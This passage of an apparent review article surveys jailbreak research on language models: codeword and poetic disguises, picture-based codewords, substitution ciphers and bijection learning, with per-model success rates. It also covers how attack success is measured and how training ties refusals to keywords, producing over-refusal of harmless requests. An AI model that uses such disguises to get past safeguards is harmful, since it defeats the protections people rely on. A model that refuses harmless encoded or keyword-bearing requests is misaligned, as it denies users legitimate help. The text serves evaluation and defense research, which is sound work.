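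Sorokoletova and colleagues tested vocabulary more directly by putting the explicit words back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. This changed the outcomes, whereas substituting moderately neutral terms did not. They conclude that the poems work through a combination of unusual style and softened vocabulary, not through any single poetic device. Thirty pairs in one model are not much evidence, but they suggest that part of a poem's effect comes from leaving out the alarming word, as a codeword's does.

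A simple classifier could tell whether a prompt was a poem or prose 98.5% of the time using the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Within each format, similar classifiers could correctly predict whether the answer would be harmful only about two thirds of the time.

Metaphors can be hard to understand, which is a drawback for the attacker. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025), a paper on systems that generate pictures from descriptions, four language models judged whether various prompts had sexual content. They classified ordinary prompts with high confidence but were very uncertain about metaphorical ones, for which Claude Opus 4.5 gave the labels "sexual" and "safe" probabilities only 6 percentage points apart. This uncertainty makes metaphors difficult to filter, but a model that has to act on a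 metaphor may be just as uncertain about its meaning.

### Codewords in pictures

A picture can also show what a codeword means. If a photograph of a bicycle workshop were edited to put a banana on the repair stand in place of the bicycle, most people would know what belonged there. Similarly, viewers can use the lettering and artwork on a familiar film poster to recall the missing word when the title is changed to "The Lord of the Carrots".

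*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on models that accept images as well as text. For comparison, it included a text-only version that followed Yona and colleagues and conveyed the meaning through sentences. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer on the first attempt.

| Model | Sentences | Replaced object | Replaced printed word |
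|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.1% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 6.8% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 31.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.3% | 30.1% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.6% | 28.1% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 34.5% | 14.9% |

Azulay and colleagues argue that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. These results give that claim mixed support. Both kinds of picture worked better than sentences on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the larger Qwen model, but worse on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The differences between models are much larger than any consistent difference between text and pictures.

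As with Llama, a later test gave lower figures. When Zhu and colleagues tried the replaced objects, Qwen3-VL-32B gave a full harmful answer to 8% of requests, GPT-5.4 Nano to 2.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 25%.

Azulay and colleagues also hid words in riddles made of analogies whose parts were all harmless. Written riddles worked better than drawn ones on all five models tested with both. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave harmful answers to 39.6% of requests with written riddles and 13.8% with drawn ones. The drawn riddles were more ambiguous, and models misunderstood them more often.

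Misunderstandings were common in the other picture attacks too. Azulay and colleagues warn that many of the attacks may therefore have failed because of the models' weak visual reasoning rather than good safety training. If so, the attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting images.

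## Ciphers and codes taught in the prompt

Unlike a codeword, which hides one term and leaves the rest of the sentence readable, a cipher can hide the whole request, and the model can answer in the same cipher.

### One-to-one maps

A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed rule. Encoding the words "oil the chain" takes a rule for nine letters:

| Letter | a | c | e | h | i | l | n | o | t |
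|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written as | q | m | x | b | r | d | v | k | f |

The result is "krd fbx mbqrv". To read it, a person finds each letter in the bottom row and writes down the one above it. This works because the rule is one-to-one, meaning no two letters share a substitute. If "a" and "i" both became "q", "chain" would turn into "mbqqv", and the reader couldn't tell from the rule alone which letter each "q" stood for.

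Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, define the cipher as a permutation $\pi$, a rearrangement of the alphabet in which every letter appears exactly once. If $m_i$ is the $i$-th letter of the message and $c_i$ is the letter that replaces it, then

$$c_i = \pi(m_i), \qquad m_i = \pi^{-1}(c_i)$$

The permutation is the key, and anyone who has it can go in either direction.

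The letter "a" can be replaced by any of 26 letters, "b" by any of the remaining 25, and so on, which gives 26! (26 × 25 × … × 1), or about $4 \times 10^{26}$, possible keys. A computer that listed a billion keys every second would need about 13 billion years to list them all.

Listing encoded phrases instead of keys doesn't help much. "Oil the chain" contains nine different letters, so it has 26 × 25 × … × 18, or about 1.1 trillion, possible encoded forms. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, concludes that developers cannot realistically train a classifier on harmful requests in every possible code.

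A cipher with this many keys can still be weak. People solve newspaper cryptograms by looking for common letters and short words, not by trying every key. The number of keys defeats a defense that relies on a list of known codes, but not one that can work out the message or detect scrambled text.

### Codes the model already knows

Base64, Morse code and ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, appear all over the internet. A model can learn such codes during pretraining, so a prompt can use them without explaining them. A prompt that uses a new code has to teach it by stating the rule, giving examples or both. Such a code redefines letters in context, so that "b", for example, means "h" for the rest of the conversation.

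Models have generally been better at the codes they already know. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tried to decode harmless text in ten ciphers. They succeeded 45% of the time with common codes, 25% with less common ones and 16% with codes the researchers considered new. Half of the test items were strings of random letters, which the models decoded much less often than real sentences, so they were evidently relying in part on guessing likely words.

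For an attacker, the drawback of a well-known code is that developers know it too and can include it in refusal training.

### Measuring whether a model has learned a code

A model can do well on encoded text without learning the code, by guessing from whatever is still readable. In *ICL Ciphers*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a control to distinguish learning the code from guessing.

Their ciphers replaced tokens rather than letters. In the reversible version, every "school" might become "apple". In the control, the same tokens disappeared, but each occurrence got a new random substitute, so "school" might become "apple" once and "river" the next time. That leaves no rule to learn. Each prompt contained encoded examples with their correct answers, such as product reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new encoded review for the model to judge. Both versions left the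 same tokens readable, so the difference in accuracy is a measure of learning:

$$\text{learning} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{reversible}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}$$

With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the reversible cipher and 64.7% under the random one, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. With 50 examples, the gap was 10.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.5 points on a sentence-completion task, but none of the four models in the main comparison gained more than 2 points on a test of what pronouns refer to.

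Most of the 72.3% score came from the readable words and from chance, which alone gives 50% when there are two possible answers. The score by itself therefore doesn't show that the model cracked the code.

The gaps may be small because the task is hard. The prompt neither stated the rule nor showed the original text, so the model had to infer the substitutions from the answers. Stating the rule makes learning much easier, so these results probably understate how well a model would do if given it. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B model under both ciphers, but its gap between the two ciphers was no larger, so by this measure it was no better at learning codes.

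Korrapati and colleagues gave a model more direct evidence by pairing encoded letters with the originals. They trained a very small model from scratch on more than 250,000 prompts, each with its own random key. It learned to decode text under new keys, about as accurately as a simple program that looked up the pairs and guessed the remaining letters from letter frequencies. It also did well on random letters, so it wasn't relying only on English spelling. The result shows that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can learn this task when trained on nothing else, but not how readily a general-purpose chatbot would learn it.

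### From fixed ciphers to bijection learning

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues showed that conversations in cipher could get past the refusal training of the leading models of the time. Some ciphers worked almost every time for several kinds of harmful request. They also concluded that ciphers absent from the pretraining data could not work, which was probably true of the models they tested.

That was no longer true a year later. Handa and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to four models in various codes and recorded how often each model decoded the request and how often it gave a harmful answer. The table compares Base64 with a code taught in the prompt, which replaced several words and listed what each replacement stood for.

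| Model | Base64: decoded | Base64: harmful answer | Taught code: decoded | Taught code: harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 98% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 46% | 92% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 44% | 82% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 16% | 90% | 88% |

The first three models could read Base64 and the code taught in the prompt about equally well, but all three gave more harmful answers in the taught code. This is consistent with their refusal training having covered Base64.

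The researchers had added a sentence to each request to encourage a full answer. With that sentence, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 66% of the requests even in plain English, which makes its 88% less impressive. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in plain English, so its 40% is much better evidence that the code made a difference.

A fixed code stops working once developers have trained against it. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) avoids this problem by generating codes at random and teaching them to the model in the prompt. (A bijection is a one-to-one map.) The attack drew harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 86.3% of the 320 requests in the HarmBench test set. At least one of eleven earlier encodings worked for 20.9% of the requests.

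The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the new attack had up to 20 tries at each request and the earlier encodings together had 11. But nine extra tries probably don't explain such a large difference. The scoring was also fairly strict, since people checked the answers an automated judge marked as harmful and threw out the false positives.

### Why codes of middling difficulty work best

Huang and colleagues varied the difficulty of their codes and found that the attack usually worked best at intermediate difficulty. When a code was close to plain English, the models interpreted the request correctly and refused it. When it was very hard, they produced gibberish or unhelpful replies. For more capable models, the attack worked best with harder codes.

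A simple formula gives this shape. Let $U(d)$ be the probability that a model understands a request in a code of difficulty $d$ and can still write a useful answer. Let $R(d)$ be the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. The probability of a harmful answer is then

$$S(d) = U(d)\,\bigl(1 - R(d)\bigr)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Code | Understands | Refuses if it understands | Harmful answer |
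|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| Hard | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The peak appears because, as codes get harder, refusal falls off sooner than understanding. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "computational overload", meaning that the model has to translate, work out an answer and judge whether the request is harmful all at once, and a harder translation leaves less capacity for the judgment. Consistent with this, they found that harder codes made models worse at ordinary exam questions. However, the same peak would appear if refusal training hadn't covered text that looked like this, so the shape of the peak isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

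The Gemini models were an exception, because the attack on them kept getting more effective as the codes got easier. In the formula, $R$ was low even when the models could read the request easily.

Under the formula, if a more capable model can read harder codes, its peak will move toward them. Whether the peak also gets higher depends on how much the model's ability to recognize harm improves along with its reading. A model that improves equally at both could be exposed to different codes without being more exposed overall.

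### Are more capable models more exposed?

Huang and colleagues argue that the peak does get higher. In a comparison on 35 HarmBench requests, the most capable model in a family was also the one most vulnerable to the attack at its best setting. Their results on the full test set are less tidy:

| Model | Bijection learning | Eleven earlier encodings combined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% |
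| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable, but Opus was slightly less vulnerable than the smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o slightly less than GPT-4o mini. The number of tries varied between models, so these small differences may not mean much. Overall, the results are weak support for a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable.

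There is better evidence that the attack cannot work when a model's ability to read the code is below some threshold. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, gave models ordinary test questions and harmful requests encoded with the same letter substitution. With no help learning the code, GPT-4.1 mini got 0% of the test questions right and gave no harmful answers. After fine-tuning on encoded text, it answered most of the test questions nearly as well in code as in English, and its rate of harmful answers was 74.3% in code against 13.3% in English. The model learned the code through fine-tuning rather than from the prompt, and some of the training examples were harmful, but the result suggests that its apparent safety before fine-tuning came from being unable to read the code.

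Li and colleagues also taught the code to two models through the prompt alone. For Gemini 3 Flash, harmful answers rose from 2.3% in English to 43.0% in code, while its scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 7.3 points. For Claude 4 Sonnet, harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0%. Claude still did well on two of the three tests, so it could read the code. How often a model gives harmful answers in code therefore depends heavily on something besides its ability to read the code.

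Handa and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in 2024. When two models decoded a cipher about equally well, the larger one tended to be safer. With the taught code, for example, Llama 3.1 70B gave a harmful answer to 54% of requests, and the 8B model to 88%. The strongest counterexample also comes from their work. Applying two ciphers in succession raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 40% to as much as 78%. The other three models could hardly decode the result, and their rates did not rise above those for a single cipher.

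Results from weak models need particular care. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried bijection learning on three small open models with 36 settings. The average success rate was 3% to 16%, depending on the model. The highest rate was 81%, on Mistral-7B, but the "code" in that setting left every letter unchanged, so the model was answering harmful requests in what was effectively plain English. No setting that changed any letters got above 28%.

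Outside ciphers, the trend seems to be the opposite. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) paired models as attackers and targets in more than 600 combinations. Success depended on the gap in capability between the two, so a given attacker did worse as its targets became stronger. This may not hold for ciphers, because an attacker who can apply a letter substitution with a short program doesn't need to become more capable as the target does.

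An attacker can use a code against a model only if the model is capable enough to read it. As models get better at reading codes, attackers can use ones that previously produced gibberish. Among models that can read a code, the evidence doesn't show that more capable ones are generally more vulnerable, and some of them understand the encoded request and refuse it.

### Reasoning models and recent results

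A model that reasons before it answers can write out the decoded request and consider it in plain English. This should help it refuse harmful requests, and with simple ciphers it does. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested single, well-known ciphers on three reasoning models. With Base64, ROT13, a shifted alphabet and reversed words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of requests and OpenAI's o4-mini to at most 16%. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 46% to 56% of requests, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a refusal.

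Reasoning also lets models read harder codes, which can make them more vulnerable. When Nguyen and colleagues combined several ciphers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful answers more often with reasoning than without it. Its rate of harmful answers also peaked higher, and at a harder cipher level. The researchers' full attack succeeded on 85.6% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80.8% to o4-mini, but it also used a fictional framing, so these rates can't be attributed to the ciphers alone.

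Newer models are much better at resisting fixed ciphers. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) evaluated a wide range of models with a test based on Yuan and colleagues' work. The scores below, for commercial models tested in November and December 2025, are the percentage of responses that the test counted as safe.

| Model | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% |
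| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.9% |

The three highest scores in the table belong to the smaller, cheaper models of their generation. But resistance to fixed ciphers doesn't necessarily extend to new ones. Gemini 3 Flash was safe 96.2% of the time on the fixed ciphers in the table, yet it gave harmful answers to 43.0% of requests written in the code that Li and colleagues taught it. The studies used different scoring, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

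A high score may also conceal a model that refuses anything encoded. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent harmless requests through the same encoding as harmful ones, mainly by swapping letters for look-alike characters. They then calculated what they call the harm gap:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. In encoded text, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests but 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only encoded harmful requests would rank Llama as the safer model, although Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

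On two of the four models tested, most of the loss came from the instructions announcing an encoded message, even when the message was in plain text. All four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently. Handa and colleagues had earlier found much less over-refusal in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When given encoded harmless requests that contained alarming words, these models refused at most 16% of them in any one cipher. The aiXamine cipher scores cover only harmful requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in newer models comes from recognizing harm and how much from refusing coded text in general.

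Rivasseau found that several newer models could learn letter substitutions that older and smaller models could not, and that the newer models' refusal training often failed when they answered without reasoning first. When they did reason, they wrote the request out in English and generally refused it. Anthropic's Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, which should make simple substitutions much less effective against it. None of these studies measured how often taught codes work on Fable 5 or the leading models released since. A model's reasoning doesn't help a separate filter that receives only the encoded text.

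## How success is measured, and what the disguise costs

Reported success rates for Doublespeak, the codeword attack, range from 6% to 88%, depending on the model and the study. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers measured success.

Attack success rate is normally a simple fraction. For a set $D$ of harmful requests, a disguise $T$ and a model $M_a$,

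$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{P \in D} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,Judge(M_a(T(P)),\,P)\,\bigr]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the judge decides the reply fulfils the original request $P$, and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 200 requests get a harmful reply, the rate is 15%.

Some studies use the name but not this formula. Yona and colleagues averaged scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting successes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) counts harmful responses rather than requests that led to one, which gives a different figure if a request gets several responses.

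### The requests and the judge

Some collections of requests are easier for attackers than others. Zhu and colleagues ran their ICO attack, which keeps refining the context around a hidden term, on GPT-5.4 Nano. It fully succeeded on 49% of requests from a collection called StrongREJECT, 57.5% from HarmBench and 69% from AdvBench.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced StrongREJECT in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because they thought the older collections of requests were poor. They found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests asked for much the same thing. Another collection included a request that GPT-4 would answer without any attack, so every attack would get credit for it.

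The choice of judge can matter far more. The crudest method, keyword matching, looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two other judges, using eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu. It scored 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% with a language model that checked whether replies were specific and convincing. The attack ranked first of the eight under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read one model's replies and found that 31 of 50 had just translated the request back into English.

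The classifier scored an attack that used a science-fiction story at 0% success, while the language model scored it at 37.3%. Because the classifier isn't consistently more lenient than the language model, no fixed correction can convert one judge's figures into another's.

The language model in that comparison followed StrongREJECT's scoring rules, and so did Yona and colleagues' judge, with some changes. The score for each reply is

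$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the reply from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and how convincing it is, and each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 4 for specific and 3 for convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.01 higher. Keyword matching also tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from people. Its inflated scores probably explain why many success rates from 2023 look too high.

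### Judging a reply in code

Redefinition also makes replies harder to judge, because their words may not have their usual meanings. A judge that hasn't been told that "piano" means "bicycle" may dismiss a successful attack as nonsense. If the model instead explains how to tune an actual piano, the attack has failed, but keyword matching will count it as a success because the model didn't refuse. Llama-3.3-70B's lesson plan on washing and storing potatoes would also have counted as a success.

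Yona and colleagues told their judge what the codeword stood for and instructed it to score each reply as if it were about the hidden term, with no credit for literal answers. This handles the clear cases, but some advice fits both meanings. "Keep it dry and out of direct sunlight" makes sense for a piano and for a bicycle, so the judge could mistake a literal answer for a vague answer to the hidden request. They also told the judge to give the higher score when in doubt, which could inflate the results, although it was supposed to count a reply with no specific, helpful information as a refusal. Yona and colleagues report that the scores agreed strongly with their own labels, which is better evidence for this judge than Souly and colleagues' tests, because those tests used different instructions.

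Ciphers are easier in this respect, since anyone with the key can decode the reply exactly. Huang and colleagues decoded each reply to their bijection learning attack and had GPT-4o-mini correct small errors, after checking that it didn't add anything. Human reviewers examined the replies that GPT-4o-mini had marked as harmful and accepted only those that were practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific. Their review lowered the success rate from 75.0% to 59.1% on GPT-4o, but only from 89.6% to 86.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could not have raised either rate, because nobody reviewed the replies marked as safe.

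The table compares these scoring rules with the one for ICO.

| | Doublespeak | Bijection learning | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, then people | GPT-4o |
| How the judge gets the meaning | It knows what the codeword stands for | It reads the decoded reply | It compares the reply with the original request |
| Possible scores | 0 to 1 | Harmful or not | Full, partial or no success |
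| Main figure | Average score | Share of requests with a harmful reply | Share of requests with a full success |
| Attempts per request | 1, or 10 for the best-of-ten result | 20 to 40 on HarmBench | Up to 25 |

A 75% success rate would therefore mean quite different things for Doublespeak and ICO. Even within one study, the definition of success can change the result severalfold. In Zhu and colleagues' rerun of Doublespeak on GPT-5.4 Nano, the success rate fell from 34% to 6% when only full successes counted.

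The definition of success can also change which attack looks stronger. Zhu and colleagues tested PAIR, in which one model keeps rewording a request to get an answer from another. Averaged over five models, PAIR at least partly succeeded on 75.3% of requests, compared with 53.5% for Doublespeak. Doublespeak was slightly ahead on full successes, with 33.2% to PAIR's 31.3%.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, and many studies count a request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

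$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. At least one therefore succeeds about 88% of the time, even though the chance for each attempt is still 10%.

This formula can overstate how much repeated attempts help. With one random code, bijection learning worked on GPT-4o 9.7% of the time. If every request had that chance, 40 attempts would have succeeded on about 98% of requests, but the actual figure was 59.1%. This is probably because some requests almost never work, however often the attacker tries. Suppose half the requests have a 20% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average chance is 10%, but 20 attempts would succeed on only about 49% of requests.

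Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons of success rates to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from Vicuna-7B, an old open model. An attack that reworded requests scored 64% with up to 25 replies per request, while the science-fiction attack scored 32% with one reply per request. When each attack could get at most five replies, the science-fiction attack scored 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The change also restricted how the rewording attack searched, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

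A harmful request can succeed without a disguise if it is tried many times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, the language model judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%. Keyword matching gave 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent text. For a fair comparison, the plain request should therefore get 100 tries if the attack does.

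More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of useless replies, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one in 25 independent useless replies. This is a particular concern for ICO, because its search stops when the judge reports a full success. Some of those successes may be useless replies that GPT-4o wrongly accepted.

### How much ability the model loses

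A model may answer a disguised request less well than a plain one. Judges often can't detect the difference, because checking whether detailed harmful instructions would work takes expert knowledge. Researchers can instead measure the difference by putting harmless questions with known answers in the same disguise.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how disguising requests affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the more damaging disguise removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. Both disguises broke the request into pieces and had the model obscure its reply, but in ways a reader could undo without seeing the prompt. A codeword changes much less of the text and may well reduce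 accuracy less.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, proposed a standard measure of the loss:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Accuracy under attack counts only the questions the model answers, so refusals don't affect it. By this measure, Claude Opus 4 loses roughly 56% and 34% of its normal accuracy under the two disguises.

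Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions, then used eight attacks to get answers anyway. The most damaging attack cut accuracy by 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little, so an attack can get past a refusal without making the answers much worse. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and larger models didn't generally lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

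In another test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusal training. They rewrote school mathematics problems to be about alarming subjects, without changing the calculations, so that the model would usually refuse. Two of the attacks got it to answer over 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The strange wording might have caused the drop, so the baseline was the model's accuracy on the same problems rewritten to be about things like unicorns and magic potions.

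Souly and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 2024. They tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Any change in its answers would therefore reflect ability rather than refusal. The attacks best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

Disguised prompts may impair models less as models improve, since Gemini 3 Flash lost little accuracy in the letter code that Li and colleagues taught it. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that some disguises reduce a model's ability much less than others, so attackers can probably find new ones that preserve more of it.

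### What a good evaluation would report

A good evaluation would report the success rate for a single attempt and show how it rises with more attempts. It would also try the undisguised requests the same number of times, because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* already reports each success rate alongside the rate of harmful responses to the undisguised requests.

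Researchers should report partial successes separately from full ones, and refusals separately from misunderstandings, since a model that failed to comply only because it misunderstood the prompt may comply once it becomes more capable. Maple and colleagues add that researchers should report how results vary across versions of an attack, since a single version may be unusually strong or weak.

Researchers should also compare the judge's ratings of coded replies with human ratings, and include literal answers that could pass for coded ones. Ideally, the judge would be a different model from any that guided the attack. Researchers should also put harmless questions with known answers in the same disguise, to measure how much ability the model loses and how often it refuses disguised questions even when they are harmless.

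Among the codeword and cipher studies, Huang and colleagues' 2024 study comes closest to this standard. They showed how success rose with the number of attempts, counted refusals and incoherent replies separately, had people check the successes, and tested the models on encoded versions of ordinary exam questions.

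## Whether refusal responds to words or to meaning

A codeword replaces an alarming word in a request without changing the request's meaning. If refusal training has taught a model to respond to meaning, the swap should make little difference once the model has worked out what the codeword stands for. If the model has learned to respond to words instead, it may comply even though it understands the request.

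### How training can tie refusal to words

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about repairing bicycles. The training data contains 1,000 such questions, each paired with a refusal, and nearly all of them include the word "bicycle". It also contains 1,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers, none of them about bicycles. A model that learns to refuse whenever a question contains the word "bicycle" will do almost as well in this training as one that learns to recognize bicycle repair under any name. The word is probably also easier to learn, because it is the same single token every time.

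Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a sum of two penalties:

$$L = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x^{h}_i, y^{r}_i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x^{b}_j, y^{a}_j)$$

The first sum covers harmful requests $x^h$, each with a refusal $y^r$, and the second covers harmless requests $x^b$, each with a helpful answer $y^a$. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the refusals get. The formula does not depend on why the model refuses. Relying on the word "bicycle" to decide when to refuse raises the total penalty only if the second sum includes harmless requests that contain the word, such as a question about the history of bicycle racing.

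Collections of harmful requests seem to be repetitive. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured how closely the requests in AdvBench resemble one another. At a moderate similarity threshold, only about 11% had no near-duplicate, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much more varied, with 84% of its requests having no near-duplicate. AdvBench and HarmBench are test collections, and leading developers don't publish their safety training data, so this is only indirect evidence about what models learn from.

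If a model's refusal depended on a particular word, that would be a case of mismatched generalization, the gap between pretraining and safety training that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Their Base64 requests looked entirely unfamiliar. Replacing one word changes a request much less, but it could have the same effect if that word appeared in nearly every relevant safety example. The concept doesn't show how wide the gap is in a current model, since developers have had three years to broaden their safety training.

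### Harmless phrases that become refusal triggers

Training can also tie refusal to words that have nothing to do with harm. Xue and colleagues define refusal triggers as the parts of a harmful training request that remain after its harmful content is removed. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". If such phrases appear in training mostly alongside refusals, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests that contain them.

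To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful training requests into harmless ones with as few changes as possible. A request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They then reworded each harmless request in three steps, moving further from the original each time. The table shows how often an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused these harmless requests before and after training. The model rarely refused anything before training.

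| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Refusals given a fifth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful original | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| First rewording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Second rewording | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Third rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The results from training only on refusals are not very informative, because a model that never sees a helpful answer may refuse everything. The last column is better evidence. Every version of the request was harmless, but the model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training data.

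Still, some of this was blanket refusal. In a related run with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, the same model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. When the harmless examples closely resembled the harmful ones, it refused only 1% of the problems. The rewordings also dropped details, so the test can't separate the effect of shared words from the effect of a shared topic.

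### Attaching refusals to chosen keywords

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, directly changed the link between refusal and individual words. Safety training replies often open with a stock refusal, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", then explain why. Kim and Kim trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B with no earlier safety training on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones. Some versions of the training data included the stock refusal followed by the explanation, and others only the explanation.

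They tested the results on XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), it has 250 safe prompts worded like harmful requests and 200 unsafe ones. A typical safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program.

The model that learned from explanations alone answered 71% of the safe prompts, compared with 39% for the model that also learned the stock refusals. Both complied with 2% of AdvBench requests. On a second collection of harmful requests, leaving out the stock refusals raised compliance from 2% to 6%, so it may have made the model slightly less safe.

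Kim and Kim then made five more versions of the training data. In each, the stock refusal appeared only for harmful requests containing one chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256. The other harmful requests got an explanation without the stock refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmless questions containing each keyword that the models answered. The middle column averages the four models trained to give the stock refusal for a different keyword.

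| Keyword in the question | No stock refusals | Stock refusals for another keyword | Stock refusals for this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 83 | 70 |
| kill | 82 | 82.5 | 76 |
| money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| steal | 64 | 65.5 | 52 |
| shoot | 88 | 88.5 | 72 |

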